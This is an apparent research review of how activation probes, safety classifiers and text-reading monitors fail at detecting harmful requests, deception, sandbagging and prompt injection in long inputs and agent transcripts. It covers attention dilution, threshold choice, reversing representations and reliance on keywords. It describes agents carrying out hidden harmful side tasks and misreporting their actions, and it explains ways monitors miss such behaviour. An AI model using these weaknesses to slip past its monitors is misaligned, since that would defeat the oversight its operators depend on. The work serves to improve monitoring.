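| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
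| Linear, moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Trained with attention, used with maximum | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Maximum | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Rolling window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Rolling window, 20 heads | 11.37% | 5.19% | 1.0% |
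| Trained with rolling window, used with maximum | 8.12% | 1.73% | 1.85% |
| Trained with rolling window, used with maximum, 20 heads | 8.35% | 0.0% | 6.53% |
| AlphaEvolve, early design | 9.28% | 7.79% | 1.11% |
| AlphaEvolve, final design | 9.74% | 4.76% | 1.72% |

Both predicted failures occurred. The mean linear probe missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of long ones. The 20-head maximum probe missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless inputs. The researchers built those inputs by adding code to short coding requests, of which the probe flagged only 1.12%. By the formula for independent windows, the probe would have the same 82% chance of at least one false positive if it checked about 153 separate short requests. The rolling-window probe's false positive rate rose only from 0.7% to 1.23%, equivalent to checking fewer than two short requests.

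The thresholds may explain part of these results. The 20-head maximum probe flagged nearly everything, so its perfect detection isn't impressive. It might have flagged much less harmless text with a threshold set on long inputs. The attention probe flagged none of the long harmless inputs, so it might have caught more attacks with a lower threshold.

AlphaEvolve is a Google system that uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it generated about 2,500 designs. Both AlphaEvolve designs in the table rely on something close to a maximum, the same remedy the researchers had found.

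Monitors that read only text can also fail on long inputs. The researchers prompted three Gemini models to judge whether the inputs were harmful. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model whose activations the probes read, missed 6.06% of the long attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13.42%. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, missed 55.41% of the long attacks and 11.37% of the short ones.

### Does retraining rule out a capacity limit?

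Training the attention probe on long inputs cut the share of long attacks it missed from 87.88% to 1.34%. It also made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for long inputs didn't fit in the processors' memory. At the running example's width, one layer's activations for a million tokens take up about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

This recovery is evidence against a capacity limit, where the vectors hold too many features for a probe to read the relevant one. Retraining changed the probe but not Gemini, and no probe can recover information that the activation vectors lack. The retrained probe detected nearly all the attacks and flagged only 1.17% of harmless inputs, so the vectors must already have contained readable evidence of the attacks.

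Dilution in the probe's own attention could explain why the first version failed. Suppose q·x is higher for harmful tokens than for harmless ones by a fixed gap. For 50 harmful tokens to receive half the attention weight, the gap must be 2.2 in a 500-token prompt and 9.8 in a 900,000-token prompt. Training on short prompts does little to produce such a large gap, whereas training on long prompts encourages it. Attention inside text classifiers can become diluted in a similar way.

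However, retraining may also have made the probe cancel interference. Long code repositories probably activate many of the same features repeatedly, such as those for file paths, function names and licence notices. If these features regularly raised or lowered the probe's readings, training on long inputs would make the probe less sensitive to their directions. In that case, interference would have caused the first probe's errors even though the attacks were readable all along. The recovery therefore rules out a loss of information, but not interference that a better probe can avoid.

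The other probes help decide between these explanations. The rolling-window probe was trained without any long examples, so it could not have learned what interference from whole repositories looks like, yet it missed only 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of harmless inputs. Its short training examples did, however, include harmless requests to review code, so it may have learned to ignore some features common in code.

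The two linear probes are an even closer comparison, since the researchers trained both as mean probes and changed only how they pooled the scores afterwards. Replacing the mean with a moving average cut the share of missed attacks from 99.13% to 1.73%. A simple weighted sum could therefore pick out most attacks at individual tokens, although the false positive rate rose to 13.55%.

Each token's vector depends only on that token and earlier text, so code that comes after a harmful request can't interfere with readings at the request's own tokens. Yet the mean probe missed nearly every long attack, including those with the request at the start. If the three positions were equally common, the attention probe must also have missed at least 64% of the attacks with the request at the start. Pooling must have caused these misses, whatever the code did to later vectors.

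Earlier text could interfere with requests that come after the code, but the results show little sign of this. The rolling-window probe missed a smaller share of long attacks than of short ones. The two sets contain different requests, so the comparison doesn't show that length helped, but 900,000 tokens of code clearly didn't hide most attacks from the probe.

These conclusions apply to explicit requests surrounded by code. A faint sign of deception in a varied transcript could be harder to read, and the length of an input doesn't show how many features are active at each token. Two further experiments would help:

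- **Retrain only the pooling.** Researchers could keep the vector that scores tokens fixed and train only q on long inputs. If detection recovered fully, the probe wouldn't have needed to cancel any interference in its scores.
- **Change the surrounding text.** They could test the retrained probe in long legal documents or emails. A probe that had learned to give local evidence enough weight should still work, while one that had learned to cancel features of code should lose some of its advantage.

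### Probes on agent transcripts

Agent transcripts add further levels of pooling, because a run has many steps and an agent may attempt the same task several times. Three studies from 2026 tested probes on such runs and show how well probes work in realistic settings. Their main comparisons vary the model, the task and the threshold, but not the length of a run or the number of concepts in it, so they don't show whether density makes probes worse.

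Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, score each step separately instead of pooling over the whole transcript. After each step, they add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and fill in the answers "Yes." and "No." in turn. The probe reads the model's activations on this short exchange, and the step's score is the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers. The model's attention has to gather the relevant evidence from earlier text, so the probe doesn't need to search thousands of tokens for it.

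They trained the probes on about 153,000 transcripts, most of them conversations containing either a truthful or a false statement, and balanced the data so that length wouldn't reveal the answer. They then tested the probes on agents with secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. In BashArena, a set of tasks for agents with extensive access to a computer system, they compared the probes with text-reading monitors at a false positive rate of 1% per step. One nonlinear probe flagged 66% to 92% of the steps from the start of the side task onwards, depending on the agent, which was more than any of the monitors flagged. The researchers set the thresholds on the same steps they used for testing, so the results are somewhat optimistic.

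These results count against the idea that late activation vectors are generally too crowded to read, since the added question comes after everything the agent has done so far. But on a similar benchmark, SHADE-Arena, a nonlinear probe on one agent, Kimi K3, had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.89 for a linear probe reading the same token. The nonlinear probe may have removed some interference, or the model may represent different kinds of deception in different directions, which no single linear probe can combine well.

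A false positive rate of 1% per step may be too high for long runs. Harmless BashArena runs averaged about 49 steps for Kimi K3 and 78 for Qwen3.5-397B. If false positives were independent, 39% and 54% of those runs, respectively, would contain at least one. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that general questions caused false positives on the long BashArena runs, so they asked whether the agent had taken actions towards a hidden side task. Longer runs give an honest agent more chances to do something the user didn't explicitly request, so these false positives don't necessarily come from crowded vectors.

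*AgentDecept*, by Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), tests whether agents misreport what they did in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. The probes score every token the agent writes, and the highest score becomes the score for the run. The probes use the activations of a separate open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processes the transcript, so they detect signs of deception in the text, not necessarily in the internal state of the agent that wrote it. The table shows how many of the 37 runs with false claims the false-claim probe detected at different thresholds.

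| False positive rate per turn | Runs with false claims detected | Harmless runs flagged if turns were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 15% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 28% |
| 5% | 100% | 56% |

The last column uses the average run length of 16 turns and is probably far too high. The probe's AUROC was 0.979. If that figure compares whole runs, a harmless run outscored a run with false claims in only 2.1% of pairs. At the 2% threshold, the probe missed 43.2% of the runs with false claims, and every harmless run it flagged must have outscored all of those. It therefore flagged at most about 5% of the harmless runs (0.021/0.432). That is much lower than 28%, so false positives may have clustered in a few runs. Researchers therefore need to measure the rate for whole runs instead of calculating it from the rate per turn.

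Gao found a much worse result with prompt injections. The task was to predict, just after an agent read an injection, whether it would follow the malicious instructions. Each test case contained ten attempts by the agent. A probe on the average activation vector had an AUROC of 0.922 for single attempts. But at a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless cases, it detected none of the 38 cases with a successful attack, and a probe on the last token detected two. At a threshold meant to flag at most 10% of harmless cases, the last-token probe flagged 18.7% of them.

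A high AUROC can hide this kind of failure because it averages over all thresholds. Suppose six of 100 harmless runs score higher than every harmful run, and the other 94 score lower. The AUROC is 0.94, but any threshold that flags no more than five harmless runs detects no harmful ones. The few harmless inputs with the highest scores determine whether a monitor is useful at a low false positive rate, and they also matter most when a monitor takes a maximum.

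Setting such a threshold reliably takes many harmless examples. Gao calculates that keeping the false positive rate below 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless cases. If the true rate were 5%, the chance that none of the 59 would cross the threshold would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A limit of 1% would require 299 cases. One of Gao's datasets had only 23, too few to set any threshold. The cases must be separate tasks, because ten attempts at one task are likely to share the same errors. If the monitor takes the maximum score, the cases should also be as long as the transcripts it will score in use, or the threshold will be too low.

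## Diluted attention, shifting directions and keyword cues

A pooling rule acts on a probe's scores after the model produces its activation vectors, so researchers can check for its effects by looking at individual token scores. Other causes of failure are harder to separate from interference because they change the token scores themselves. The model's attention may bring too little of a harmful passage to the position where a monitor reads activations. The direction that represents a concept may change during a conversation, or the probe may have learned to detect certain words instead of the concept.

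### How attention dilutes a passage

Attention inside a model can become diluted in the same way as the attention in a probe's pooling rule. If one relevant token scores higher than each of n others by a gap of Δ, its softmax weight is

1/(1 + ne^(−Δ))

If one token's attention score is 8 higher than each of the others, it gets 91% of the attention weight among 300 other tokens but only 9% among 30,000. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that this gap must grow with the logarithm of the text's length to keep the weight steady. If the scores can't exceed a fixed limit, even the largest weight approaches zero as the text grows, according to *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026).

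Dilution weakens the signal from a passage, while interference adds errors from other features, and the two can combine. In the running example with 100 active features, interference typically shifts a reading by 0.16. A feature that arrives with a value of 0.91 is easy to read despite that error, but the same feature at 0.09 is not. The number of active features is the same in both cases, and a probe on the passage's own tokens could still find the feature.

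Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution directly in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*. They trained a small language model to name the document that answers a question, with up to 10,000 documents in its input. They split the output of one attention layer into the part from the right document and the part from everything else. The share in the table is the length of the right document's part divided by the length of the whole output.

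| Documents in the input | Right document's share of the output | At least one head ranks it first | Model names it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 98% | 95.8% |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 51% | 43.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 33% | 18.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 8% | 0.2% |

The tokens of each document could attend only to that document, so the other documents couldn't affect its vectors. The failure must therefore have arisen when the model gathered information at the question. One version of the model multiplied its attention scores by a factor that grew with the logarithm of the number of documents. With 10,000 documents, it named the right one about 17% of the time. Letting the later layers attend only to the 256 most promising documents raised the figure to 18.8%, close to the 20.2% of a conventional search model trained on the same data.

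In the table, the heads ranked wrong documents first more often as the number of documents grew. Dilution doesn't explain this, because a softmax never changes the order of the scores. More documents mean more chances for a wrong one to score highest, and overlap between the vectors the heads compare could add to the problem.

### Safety classifiers on long text

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, studied dilution in guardrails, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. They tested 13 models, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting, making 15 classifiers. They took short safe and unsafe passages from 17 existing test sets and surrounded each with neutral Wikipedia text, bringing the total length to between 256 and 32,768 words.

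Recall, the share of unsafe passages that a classifier flags, fell from 76.0% at the shortest length to 25.1% at the longest, averaged over the 13 models with the strict settings. WildGuard's recall fell from 86.4% to 0.1%, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's fell only from 83.7% to 68.9%. When Chen and colleagues filled inputs of the same lengths with copies of the unsafe passage, average recall fell much less, from 85.4% to 67.5%.

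They conclude that dilution, not length, causes most of the loss. The comparison is good evidence that length alone isn't the main cause, but it doesn't separate dilution from interference. Wikipedia articles add many new concepts that copies of one passage don't, so the two kinds of filler differ in variety as well as in the share of unsafe text. Repetition also gives a classifier many chances to detect the unsafe content, so the test may understate the effect of length.

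The classifiers' accuracy on safe passages was on average only 1.3 percentage points lower in long texts than in short ones. Random interference usually increases both false positives and false negatives, so this result is some evidence against it. Interference is still possible, because in a model that rescales its vectors to a fixed length, extra active features can cause false negatives without causing false positives.

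To look for the mechanism, Chen and colleagues measured attention in six of the models at the last token before the verdict. As the text became 128 times longer, the share of attention on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, but it rose when the filler was copies of the passage. Across the 48 combinations of model and length, recall was higher when the passage received more attention, even after adjusting for length (a correlation of 0.56). Differences between the six models could account for some of that correlation.

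They then changed what the models could attend to, using texts of 8,192 words or more:

- **Only the unsafe passage visible:** recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%.
- **Only an equal amount of filler visible:** the models still flagged 24.0% of the texts, so some of their correct verdicts may not have depended on the unsafe passage.
- **More attention to the unsafe passage:** Chen and colleagues selected the 5% of attention heads that focused on it most consistently. Multiplying these heads' attention to the passage by eight raised recall by 6.4 points. The same change to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

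Hiding the filler removes both dilution and any interference the filler causes, so the large gain in the first test fits either explanation. The last test is more specific because it leaves all the filler in place. It shows that the passage's own vectors still held usable evidence that the models had underweighted. However, its gain was less than a third of the first test's, so dilution in these heads explains only part of the loss.

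Chen and colleagues also tried two remedies that don't require knowing where the unsafe passage is. Sharpening the attention of the selected heads raised the average F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, from 65% to 76%. Splitting the text into chunks and flagging it if any chunk looked unsafe raised the score to 82%. But chunking also raised the false positive rate from 16.9% to 29.4%, as usually happens when a single chunk is enough to flag the whole text.

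### Does the content of the filler matter?

The closest thing in *LongGuard* to a test of competing concepts is a comparison between randomly chosen Wikipedia filler and Wikipedia filler on topics similar to the unsafe text. Length, position and the unsafe passage were the same in both. Recall was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher with the related filler at every length. It should have been lower if similar concepts had interfered with the unsafe one and hidden it.

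Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the model sensitive to risk, but interference could produce the same result. An encyclopedia article about explosives may activate features that overlap positively with the unsafe-content feature and raise its reading. If so, the classifiers would also flag more harmless passages surrounded by related text. The comparison covers only unsafe passages, so it can't show whether the classifiers became more accurate or just more likely to answer "unsafe". Either way, the effect is small compared with a fall of 50 points.

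Recall declined similarly with other kinds of filler. From the shortest to the longest texts, it fell by 41 points with chat conversations, 35 with computer code and 33 with Chinese Wikipedia text. Even at 256 words, recall was 69% with conversations and 84% with code, so the kind of filler matters as well as the amount. These figures come from only about 50 unsafe passages at each length, and Chen and colleagues didn't measure how many features each kind of filler activated.

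The position of the unsafe passage affected recall much more than the topic of the filler did. In user prompts of 16,384 words, average recall was 31 points higher when the passage came at the start or end than when it was in between. Moving a passage doesn't change how many concepts the text contains, so the number of concepts can't explain this difference. Researchers also reported in 2026 that language models acting as monitors miss more dangerous actions in longer agent transcripts.

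Hiding text from a model can itself lower accuracy, which makes it an unreliable way to study the effect of length. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that two models lost at least 7.9% of their performance with 30,000 hidden tokens between the evidence and the question. But in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), a model retrieved facts with 96% to 99% accuracy when 32,000 tokens of neutral filler were visible, and only 48% to 54% when the same filler was hidden. Hidden tokens leave long gaps between the positions of visible ones, which models never encounter in training. If the hidden filler in Chen and colleagues' test left such gaps, the 70.2% may understate how well the models could have done.

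The high accuracy with visible filler also shows that extra text needn't dilute attention much if the text doesn't compete for attention. Similarly, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that neutral padding changed a model's behaviour less than additional list items did.

A better test would keep the unsafe passage's share of the text fixed and change only how varied the filler is. One version could repeat a single neutral paragraph, and another could use hundreds of different ones. If both kinds of filler drew equal attention, dilution would reduce recall equally in both versions, while interference from the filler's concepts should reduce it more in the varied one. Researchers could also run a probe on the unsafe passage's own tokens. If the probe still detected the unsafe content but the final verdict missed it, the information would have been lost between those tokens and the verdict.

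### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A probe also depends on its feature keeping the same direction. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested whether features do this, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions, gave the model each question with both possible answers, and recorded the activation vector at the answer. They trained a linear probe on these vectors to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. They then asked questions after various conversations and measured how much higher the probe scored the factual answers than the non-factual ones. A negative difference means the probe scored the non-factual answers higher.

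In a very short conversation, the user announced that it was "opposite day", and two examples of false answers followed. The probe then scored false answers to new science questions as more factual than the true ones. A probe for ethical answers also reversed, and both reversals recurred in Qwen3 14B.

These probes might have learned to detect the answer the assistant was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the new probe had to identify factual answers with or without the instruction. They used this more robust probe for the rest of the main experiments.

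It still reversed in two longer conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. In both, the reversal affected questions about the conversation's topic, while the probe continued to work on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The model's own answers changed similarly. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

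Several further tests narrow down the cause:

- **Who wrote the conversation:** the scripts came from other sources, but a conversation about consciousness that Gemma itself took part in had a similar effect.
- **Role:** in a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the probe's readings switched back and forth with the speaker.
- **Fiction:** science fiction stories on related themes changed the readings much less, even though one prompt had asked for ten pages.
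- **Model size:** the effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

Lampinen and colleagues think the representations adapt to the role the model is playing. They studied only a few conversations and concepts, and they note that asking the question might itself affect the representation. The probe might also track something close to factuality, such as what the current character would assert. In that case the direction for truth may not have moved, but a monitor relying on the probe would still be wrong. *Representations in Motion* (2026) cites several other recent studies in which models reorganised their representations as context built up.

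### Why the active count makes no difference

The earlier formula for a reading assumed that the probe responds to its own feature at full strength. If the feature's direction can change, the formula becomes

reading of feature i = gzᵢ + Σ zⱼcᵢⱼ

where g is the probe's response to the feature's current direction. It is 1 in the kind of text used for training, 0 if the direction has become perpendicular to the probe, and −1 if it has reversed. Interference affects only the sum. With g = −1, a present feature reads −1 even if nothing else is active, so the probe fails at an active count of one. A wider layer wouldn't help, and neither would a lower threshold, because absent features would cross it before present ones did.

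Random interference can make a probe useless, but not consistently wrong. It pushes the AUROC towards 0.5, whereas a reversal pushes it towards 0. Lampinen and colleagues' measure is also well protected against interference from the conversation. It compares two answers to the same question in the same context, so anything the conversation adds equally to both vectors cancels out.

If the conversations had crowded the activation vectors with too many features, the probe should have become worse on the general questions as well as those about the topic.

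The practical test for a monitor in use is to train a new probe on labelled examples from later in the conversation. If the new probe works and its direction is very different from the original probe's, the information is still there but its representation has changed. A new probe might also improve accuracy by reducing interference, so comparing the two directions matters as much as measuring the improvement.

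### Probes that rely on keywords

A probe can perform well in tests without detecting the intended concept. Two studies from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) examined this by removing the most obvious clues.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests probes for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), sycophancy and bias. Transcripts of such behaviour often contain text that reveals it, such as a system prompt requesting it or reasoning that mentions it. Filtering out this text reduced the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The researchers also trained models to behave in these ways without mentioning the behaviour. On those models, AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging, which is almost chance, and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.89 and 0.74 on unfiltered transcripts. Interference is an unlikely explanation for the effect of filtering,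 since removing text should, if anything, leave fewer concepts to tell apart.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing the most predictive words lowered the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe with no evidence left would score about 0.5, so the remaining cues must have pointed to the wrong label. In a small pilot, training on pairs of prompts with the same vocabulary but different intent made probes more reliable.

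In the earlier paper *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared probes with simple classifiers that only count words and short phrases. These classifiers have no activation vectors, so superposition cannot affect them. Most were more than 95% accurate on familiar kinds of data, compared with more than 98% for the probes. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process.

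Phrasing also affected the probes' accuracy. When Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of a request but kept its structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread, the probes classified only 8% to 37% of the harmless versions correctly. Paraphrasing those versions raised accuracy to between 83% and 100%.

### Keywords in text with many topics

A probe that relies on keywords can get worse on text with many topics even if no features interfere, because each topic brings its own vocabulary. Suppose 2% of harmless topics include a word that triggers a false positive, and one such word is enough to flag the whole text. If topics are independent, the false positive rate rises to about 10% for five topics and 64% for 50, the same growth as for a maximum over independent windows. A plot of false positives against the number of concepts in a text would rise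 steeply, and a reader might attribute the rise to superposition.

Such a probe has a large overlap with the feature for a particular word or subject because the word was a good predictor in the training data, not because the layer lacked room to keep the features apart. A wider layer wouldn't remove the overlap, but training examples that use the same word harmlessly might.

Requiring more evidence also helps. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to average the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens, so that one alarming term could not decide the result. The training also penalised uneven scores on harmless examples. On biological questions with Llama 3.1 8B, these probes scored 82% on a measure of accuracy at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, compared with 65% for an earlier method that gives most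 weight to the highest-scoring windows.

They also wrote 448 innocent prompts around 64 dangerous-sounding biological terms, using contexts such as crossword clues and spelling corrections. Every probe did worse on these prompts than on the main biological test sets, and so did a language model fine-tuned as a classifier.

He, Sel and colleagues report that even their improved probe gets worse on long professional conversations full of technical terms. Keyword cues would explain this, but a large number of active concepts could also contribute, and their experiments don't separate the two. To separate them, researchers could use harmless conversations of equal length and independently vary the number of topics and the number of alarming terms. If false positives rose only with the alarming terms, keywords would be the likely cause. If they also rose with the number of harmless topics, and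 a word-counting classifier showed no such rise on the same texts, interference would be much more plausible.
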